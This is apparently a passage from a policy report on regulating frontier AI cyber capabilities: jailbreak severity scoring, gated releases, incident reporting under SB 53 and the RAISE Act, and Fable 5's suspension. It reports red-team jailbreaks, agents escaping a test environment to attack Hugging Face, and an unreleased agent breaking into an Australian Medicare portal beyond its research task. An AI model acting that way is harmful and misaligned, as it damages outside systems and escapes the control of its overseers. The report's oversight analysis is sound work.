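Case A might alarm the press more because anyone could repeat it, but it gives attackers nothing they don't already have. Case B is dangerous even though only one outsider knows about it. If the researcher's notes leaked, discoverability would rise from zero to the full score even though the model hadn't changed.

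A jailbreak's severity rating also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Since open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by only months, some jailbreaks could fall from severe to informational within a year.

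A relative scale helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, because blocking an answer achieves little if a free model gives the same one. The scale is less suitable for deciding how much danger the public should accept. If every company released models that could write working exploits, a jailbreak producing such exploits would score close to zero on capability gain even as the number of attacks rose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern, that companies measuring their risk against their competitors' could all weaken their standards together.

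The score also depends heavily on who assigns it. Anthropic's evidence about the Amazon report implies a capability gain of almost zero, which would place that jailbreak at or near the bottom of the scale. But Anthropic ran those comparisons itself while trying to get its product back on sale. The rule against lowering a level does not correct a first score that is too low.

Public claims of jailbreaks raise the same problem. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. The company concluded that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic may well be right, but a government relying on the scale would need an assessor independent of both the company and the researcher.

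By September 2026 Anthropic was using the four axes in its own releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for that model, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. Its example of critical severity is a jailbreak that is universal, easy to find and easy to use, on a model that adds greatly to an attacker's abilities. A universal jailbreak known only to a few criminals might not meet that description, so reporting no evidence of a critical jailbreak is a weaker claim than reporting no evidence of a universal one. The card also reports that one contractor looked for a universal jailbreak and found none.

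That contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the records and decided one was permitted use. Of the other ten, four ended in a working exploit, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well on their own. If Anthropic is wrong, testing only Fable 5.1's output would miss some of the risk.

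Fable 5.1 also lets every user look for flaws in source code, the text programmers write. It still blocks searching compiled programs for flaws, which more often helps attackers. Some of what the Amazon researchers obtained in June may therefore no longer count as a bypass. The change reduced the number of harmless requests blocked, but it makes the two versions' bypass rates harder to compare.

### Three standards a government could set

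Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. It has a commercial interest in this view, but the view is supported by the fact that UK AISI quickly bypassed some of the strongest safeguards then on the market. A sensible standard has to work even if someone could eventually find a way around every model's safeguards.

A government could allow a model on the market only while nobody knows a way to bypass its safeguards. The rule is simple, but if every model has a bypass, a model would pass only because nobody had looked hard enough, and a carelessly tested model could do better than a carefully tested one. Developers would also have a reason to discourage outside researchers, since any bypass they reported could end sales. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new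 model deployments" across the industry. That seems right if officials applied such a rule consistently, but they could also apply it selectively to justify removing almost any model they chose.

A standard that rules out only severe bypasses avoids this. Fable 5 would have met it in June if Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right. Officials would have to choose a level on a scale like the one above and appoint someone independent to assign scores. They would also have to specify how hard testers must look, because ten experts working for a month will find things that two experts working for a day will not. A usable rule might read: "A team of ten specialists with full API access must fail to find a jailbreak of CJS-3 or above in ten working days." The numbers are invented, but without a required amount of testing, a developer could meet the standard by testing very little.

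Under such a rule, officials would still know little about what happens when someone finds a severe jailbreak on day eleven. A safety case can cover this. Stelling and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. The argument usually takes one of three forms: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards prevent harm despite it, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. For misuse of Fable 5, a developer would have to argue mainly from the safeguards, because Mythos 5's results show that the underlying model has the ability.

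In a safety case for Fable 5, Anthropic could admit that some jailbreaks will succeed and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It might show that most successful jailbreaks reach only the safety margin, that monitoring would detect attackers before they finished a long attack, and that it could block a new technique quickly. A reviewer can test each claim separately, but would also have to check whether the safeguards fail together, since one good disguise could get past several of them.

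Stelling and colleagues recommend setting requirements in advance that pair a sign of risk with a test of the developer's controls. For example, once a model can complete a long simulated network attack, a government might require its developer to show that it can block a newly reported jailbreak within 24 hours. A developer that fails the test should pause deployment or development until it passes. The thresholds should include a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

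A safety case can fail only if it is judged against a defined level of acceptable risk, and companies are not yet good at defining one. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of 12 developers, and each scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many developers use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores reflect what the companies put in writing, so actual practice may be better or worse.

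Judging a safety case also takes much more work than judging a list of known bypasses. The developer writes the argument and chooses the evidence, so a reviewer needs enough technical skill and access to find what the developer left out. If a small testing body like CAISI took on many cases, it might not be able to review them well.

The most workable arrangement is probably a safety case that includes a fixed test for severe bypasses. If testers found a severe bypass, officials would have a clear reason to refuse or delay the release, and the developer would have to plan for bypasses the testers missed. The safety case should also state what kind of bypass would end the approval and how long the developer would have to repair a lesser one. If such terms had existed in June, officials could have checked the Amazon report against them before deciding whether to restrict Fable 5.

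## Setting conditions on who may use the model

If a model's safeguards are too weak for public release, its developer can still give the model to selected users or release it without its most dangerous functions. In 2026, American officials began to influence these decisions, mainly by objecting and asking.

### The options between full release and none

Most of the conditions below are meant to stop people misusing the model, and all of them leak.

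| Condition | Harm it reduces | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | Criminals cannot simply sign up | A partner's employee misuses the model, or a thief steals a partner's login |
| Sensitive features withheld | Ordinary customers get no help with attacks | Jailbreaks, or an attack split into requests that look harmless |
| Two versions of one model | The public cannot use abilities that vetted defenders need | Someone jailbreaks the public version or gets into the other one |
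| Geographic limits | Foreign spies and criminals lose easy access | Users disguise their location or buy through a company in a permitted country |
| Identity checks | People the company has banned cannot easily return | Stolen identities and front companies |
| Required monitoring | The developer can stop a long attack partway | Attackers spread their work over many accounts, and a single harmful answer arrives before anyone reacts |
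| Expansion in steps | An early mistake affects few users | Early users behave well, so misuse appears only after access widens |

Giving more vetted users access helps more defenders but also raises the chance of a leak. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance of letting an outsider use its access within six months, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 18% with 20 partners, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen account can be closed, so the damage depends largely on how quickly the developer notices. Developers therefore have good reason to monitor even trusted partners.

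A limited release is also a poor test of whether safeguards prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still work normally. A small group of trusted companies can answer the second question well, but it is unlikely to reveal much about the first because those companies have little reason to misuse the model.

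Enforcing limits by country or nationality requires knowing who the users are. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank.

Restrictions can shut out defenders as well. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but the models refused. According to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026), Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model instead. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had the same trouble with leading models. In August OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of its public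 model.

### Who decided what in four cases

| Model | What the government required | What it asked for | What the company chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Nothing on the public record | Not to add about 70 organisations in April | To withhold the model from the public, pick about 50 partners and later add about 150 |
| GPT-5.6 | Nothing on the public record | A preview limited to partners it approved | To comply, while objecting publicly |
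| GPT-6 Astra | Nothing on the public record | No request to limit customers on the public record | To reserve advanced cyber work for selected testers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing on the public record | Nothing on the public record | To shelve the planned public release |

After the June export controls, the line between requiring and asking was less clear in practice than in law.

### Project Glasswing

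Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview to the public and created Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start in using it. The programme began in April 2026 with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

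The Next Web notes that the expansion the White House opposed at the end of April would have brought the total to roughly 120. Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, attribute the objection to an unnamed administration official. Anthropic disputed one of the reported reasons, a shortage of computing power. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The spokesperson described the talks with the government as collaborative.

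On 2 June, about five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of "close collaboration" with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, but it does not mention government approval or explain what happened to the objection. Officials may have dropped it, or Anthropic may have changed the list or the security requirements to satisfy them. The objection probably delayed some organisations' access, but the public record does not show that it permanently excluded any of them.

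The new partners were in more than 15 countries and included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would cause catastrophic harm. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Samsung and NATO were among the new partners.

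### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch, according to a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by the Center for American Progress. In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners, according to one unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said the request was made because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI confirmed that the government had requested a limited preview. Axios calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

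On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's announcement says that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". That could mean only that officials knew who had access, whereas approval implies that they could have refused a company. Altman's written complaint about "the idea of the government picking the customers", reported by the Al Habtoor Research Centre, supports Axios' account.

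OpenAI complied because it thought this was the fastest route to a wide release, but it argued that such a process should not become the long-term default. CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

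A White House official denied that the government had approved anything and said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official was formally right, since no law required OpenAI to obtain permission. But Quartz (2026) points out that the restricted rollout went beyond the voluntary review in the June executive order, which does not provide for holding back a public launch until officials are satisfied.

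### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

The rollout began on 3 September, according to AFP. OpenAI made the general model widely available but limited advanced cyber work to a small group of "alpha testers". Customers of Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for cyber defenders, were to get access next. Forlini reports that the testers include the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

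OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. A monitor also checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI expects these measures to interrupt some legitimate work. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

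OpenAI presents the restrictions as its own decision under its own framework. It plans to widen access when it is confident that Astra has "the right calibration", but Forlini reports no measure of this. OpenAI regards selling models for cyber defence as an important source of revenue, so it has a commercial reason to widen access soon.

OpenAI next made a stricter decision, shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to a 28 September Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

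Vetting customers would have done little to stop the model from exceeding its instructions. Even when working for a trustworthy hospital security team, such a model could attack someone else's computers. Monitoring might catch an attack, and having fewer users would make one less likely, but neither would correct the model's behaviour, so it was reasonable to withhold the model.

### Choosing trusted partners

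Under Executive Order 14409, the government and the developer choose trusted partners together, but the order sets no criteria for choosing them. In July, CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models. In the same report, a White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) links the change to a government programme called Gold Eagle.

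Companies that want to become partners do not know how to qualify, though The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". When the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users on 26 June, it approved more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them already in Glasswing, but did not disclose why they qualified. Organisations that Anthropic had chosen for Glasswing in April therefore seem to have had a better chance of government approval in June.

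Liu's article for the Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A hypothetical criterion would be "any company whose software runs in at least 500 hospitals". Companies could then see whether they qualified, and a rejected applicant could cite the rule. NIST could publish the criteria without revealing the partners' names or how they protect their systems.

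A sensible argument for starting with large American companies is that their software runs almost everywhere, so one repair can protect millions of people who never use the model. A rural hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, but only after it installs the update, and Microsoft will not find the mistakes in the hospital's own network settings. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, Vice President JD Vance had warned technology executives that models like Mythos could let attackers cripple small banks, hospitals and water plants. These organisations are also the least likely to have staff who could apply for access and use it well.

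Early access to a general-purpose model also has commercial value. A bank or software company with GPT-5.6 could use it for ordinary programming while its competitors waited. That advantage lasted only 13 days, but it would be much larger if previews ran for months.

OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months. The intended users include state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The subsidy removes part of the cost, but a small water company would still need someone to check the model's findings and repair its systems.

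In June, the EU and several European governments joined an American-led agreement on AI supply chains and critical minerals while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concludes that the United States will treat allies as trusted partners only in some cases. At the G7 summit in France, Canadian and French leaders worried about depending on American companies when Washington could cut off access without warning.

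Glasswing has partners in more than 15 countries, so American companies do not exclude foreigners as a rule. But a foreign hospital or ministry has little say if American officials object. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about access as moving out of open politics and into national security. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the embargo conflicts with the administration's aim of exporting American AI, because unreliable access encourages other countries to build their own systems.

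### How much time restriction buys

Restricting a model gives defenders an advantage until attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere. In July, UK AISI estimated that two Chinese open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, which is a rough guide to how long that advantage lasts.

The gap between open-weight and frontier models depended on the task, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On short exercises, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4 months older. On The Last Ones, a longer simulated network attack, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost 7 months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 5 months behind on the short exercises, but on the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier. AISI considers the network attack results weaker evidence because they come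 from fewer tests.

If open models trail by 4 to 7 months, they would reach abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, between early August and early November 2026. UK AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump Mythos Preview made. In its later test with CAISI, Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at attack tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. August was therefore probably too early an estimate for the most difficult skills. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

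Defenders may also have less time than the gap suggests. The Al Habtoor Research Centre cites researchers who found that GLM-5.2 could already match Mythos at finding bugs, though finding bugs is only part of carrying out an attack. Attackers could also steal a partner's access or jailbreak a rival closed model such as GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes that model's strong results.

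American restrictions cannot extend the period by holding back open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after their release. Attackers can run such a model privately and remove its safeguards, often at lower cost. UK AISI paid about $85 for one long run on The Last Ones with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated that a run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

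In the time they gain, defenders have to find flaws, verify them, report them to the software's maintainers, write fixes and get users to install them. Anthropic says the steps after finding flaws are now the bottleneck. By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. If all of them still needed fixing on 2 June, partners would have had to fix about 1,060 a week to finish by 7 August, or about 440 a week by 7 November.

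Delays in granting access also reduce the time available to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Some organisations joined Glasswing on 2 June, eight weeks after the April announcement. Suppose one of them, a software company, then needed 3 weeks to find its flaws and 5 to repair them, and its customers took 8 weeks to install the updates. The work would end 24 weeks after the announcement. With a 4-month gap, about 17 weeks, attackers would have 7 weeks to exploit the flaws in systems not yet updated. With a 7-month gap, about 30 weeks, customers would finish updating 6 weeks before the gap ended. If the company had received access after one week instead of eight, the work would have taken 17 weeks and finished at about the end of the shorter gap.

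A two-week preview like GPT-5.6's is useful mainly for testing, because few organisations could find and fix many software flaws and install the updates in that time. If officials want a restriction to protect the public, they need to give important software makers access within days and help small operators install the fixes. Careful vetting makes a leak less likely, but a month of vetting uses up one of the four to seven months the restriction was meant to gain.

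## Watching the model after release

When officials clear a model for release, they judge one version of it against the attacks known at the time. The model and the known attacks can both change quickly. Within three days of Fable 5's launch in June 2026, the US government had learned of a way past the model's safeguards.

Developers also update their models. Fable 5.1, for instance, lets every user look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5 restricted. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a developer to publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). But each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides which changes are substantial. A series of small updates might never lead to a new report.

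Customers also connect a model to new tools, give it access to company systems or, if the weights are public, train it further, and the developer may not see these changes. New York Governor Kathy Hochul allowed for such changes when she signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025. Her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lets a developer explain the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a model that an unaffiliated party has modified.

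Some behaviour is too rare for tests to reveal. Suppose a model breaks into an outside computer in one task out of a million. Testers who ran 10,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of seeing it happen, but if the model handled 10 million tasks a day after release, it would happen about ten times a day.

### Where the information comes from

The developer's logs are the fullest record of what a model did, and usually nobody else has them. In August 2026 OpenAI found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government portal in June. It found this by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026), which it was doing because its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Without that attack, the evidence might have gone unnoticed much longer.

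Victims are sometimes the first to notice an intrusion. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, KQED reports. The company recognised the work of an AI agent, but the public did not learn whose models were responsible until OpenAI came forward days later. In the Australian case, the government did not notice the intrusion, and its investigation will examine why its systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

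Outside researchers find ways around a model's safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, and watchdog groups can compare a company's conduct with its written promises. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber risk. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group was alleging a breach of state law. It could make the complaint without access to OpenAI's systems, but it could not inspect them to confirm that the safeguards were missing.

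A developer's staff and contractors know more about its models than outsiders do. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research institute LawAI, points out that companies hired to evaluate models get no protection from retaliation, so an evaluator that reports a client to the state may lose that client.

Governments can also test a released model again. CAISI's agreements allow this, and by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, though NIST did not say how many took place after release. Retesting works well for a known problem, because officials can try a newly reported way around the model's safeguards on the current version. It is much less likely to uncover a problem that occurs once in a million tasks.

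Threat intelligence, the information that security companies and agencies collect about attackers' tools and methods, can connect incidents that look unrelated to each victim. If the same jailbreak turned up in attacks on five companies, an agency that saw all five could trace them to one model. California has put incident reporting close to threat intelligence. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, posts its guidance on the page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The same page lists a network through which states share information on cyber threats.

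### What developers have to report

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also sets reporting duties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Largely aligned with California since amendments signed in March 2026 |
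| Who is told | The Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, the police or another suitable authority | A new state office |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services |

SB 53 counts four things as critical safety incidents:

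- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

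A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt.

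SB 53's reporting threshold is strange for a law meant to warn officials early. According to the law's findings, timely reports should let the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

New York gives developers less time than California to report an incident, but the two periods may start at different moments. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. Under the agreement behind the New York law, the 72 hours run from the company's determination that a critical safety incident has occurred (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). If a company took more than 12 days after discovering an incident to make that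 determination, New York's deadline would fall later than California's. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so it may be able to limit companies' discretion over when they make the determination.

California's SB 53 starts the reporting deadline when a developer discovers an incident, but it does not define discovery. A developer that rarely reads its logs will discover incidents late or never, so the law puts the tightest deadlines on the companies that watch their models most closely.

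SB 53's penalties are small for large frontier developers, which it defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. New York's original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but lawmakers later rewrote much of the Act.

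### The agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal evaluation in which an unreleased model researched public spending on medicine. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal. Australian documents date the intrusion to 19 June because it was already early morning in Australia.

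OpenAI later said the model had found a way to run instructions on the server through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, and the Australian government said it knew of no wider compromise of the network. Both made these statements while investigations were still under way.

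OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month.

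The email came 84 days after the intrusion, and OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for the first 54 of those days. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the remaining 30. To shorten the first 54, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents as they worked, or at least read the logs sooner.

| Rule | When the clock would have started | Deadline | Would the event have qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|
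| SB 53, ordinary report | 11 August, on discovery | 26 August | Probably not |
| SB 53, emergency report | Never: nobody faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | No |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | When OpenAI determined that a critical safety incident had occurred, 11 August at the earliest | 14 August at the earliest | Probably not |
| An invented rule: tell the victim within 72 hours of discovery | 11 August | 14 August | Yes |

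Three of California's categories clearly do not fit the incident. Nobody stole or altered the model's weights, nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category is deception of the developer. The agent got around Services Australia's controls, but nothing on the public record shows that it deceived OpenAI. The exception for tests meant to provoke deception would not have applied, because OpenAI was testing the model's ability to do research.

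California officials had already taken a similar view of a more serious case, the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents had escaped from OpenAI's own test environment. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI also ruled out three of the four categories for the attack and found it far from clear that the fourth, deception, applied.

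Even a report that met California's deadline might not have reached Australia. SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments or victims. Someone in the US federal government would have had to decide to tell the Australian government. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and that exchange across borders was particularly weak.

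The case has strengthened support for broader duties. On 18 September, days before Albanese's disclosure, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California officials to recommend a definition of "critical safety incident" that covers loss of control. He cited the Hugging Face attack as the example (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). The recommendations he released on 18 November would expand incident reporting, but they are not yet law.

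In August, OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That conduct closely matches what OpenAI's agent had done in Australia. By then, OpenAI's security team had known about the intrusion for about two weeks, but the company had not yet told the Australians.

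### What governments can do with a report

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. The incident provisions give it no power to order changes to a model, and LawAI considers the consequences of a report unclear. The office could pass a report to the federal government, and CAISI could then retest the model under its agreement with the developer. But no law requires the office to refer the case or CAISI to act on it.

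A government can also warn others who may be at risk. In Australia, officials suspected that the agent might have affected three more bodies: the health institute it had tried first, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, and Victoria's health department. A warning helps such organisations check the right dates and systems and repair the flaw, which an ordinary criminal could use just as well as an AI agent.

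Investigations can reveal facts that a company's own notice omits. Australia set up a task force, and a parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October, after Sam Altman declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, monitor new models more closely during training and review its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The most detailed timeline came later, in almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a senator had requested. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was conducting an inquiry in September.

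Officials need a separate legal power to order changes. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so California's attorney general could act against a company that misrepresented its safeguards. That is different from making the company repair them. The November recommendations would go much further by letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports.

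### Disclosure without spreading the danger

If OpenAI had published its agent's method on 11 August, anyone could have used it against the Medicare portal, which nobody had yet repaired. Telling Services Australia privately that day would have carried almost no such risk, so the danger of spreading the technique cannot explain the 30-day delay. Kwon made a similar point at the hearing, saying it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

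Some early reports will be wrong, and if the threshold is low, a small office may receive more of them than it can investigate. Even when there are few reports, one can be delayed. The Australian email was labelled as a security vulnerability, arrived in an inbox for public tips, and took days to reach anyone senior. A designated government contact and a short form that distinguishes an actual intrusion from a possible flaw would have helped more than a stricter deadline for OpenAI alone.

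Deciding what to tell the public is harder. A working jailbreak prompt helps attackers as soon as it appears, but a general account of what the model was doing and what it reached mostly helps other developers check their own logs, and it can usually be published without the prompt. Governments may also have their own reasons to keep an incident quiet. The Australian documents show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

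The public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and even the versions that legislators and the governor see may omit what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The public will have to rely on an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, the first due on 1 January 2027. That summary may leave out the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of 2026, because the state decided that it fell below the threshold.

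## Suspending a released model and restoring it

When officials learn of a serious problem in a released model, they can ask the developer to withdraw it or use a legal power to force a withdrawal. The European Union's AI Act includes such a power. The United States has no law designed for recalling an AI model, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

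### From release to return

The best evidence about the case is the department's two letters to Anthropic, which news organisations obtained, and public statements by the company and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Almost everything publicly known about the private calls of 11 and 12 June comes from unnamed sources. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) draws on conversations with more than half a dozen people on various sides. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes the second letter.

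| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners | Anthropic's announcement |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass his researchers found | Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon |
| 12 June | Lutnick's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and both models are offline for everyone by 10 p.m. | The letter, Anthropic's statement and press reports |
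| 14–16 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington but reach no settlement | Press reports, partly from a person close to Anthropic |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government | Court complaint |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again; Fable 5 stays offline | The second letter |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws all the controls | His public statement |
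| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic's announcement |

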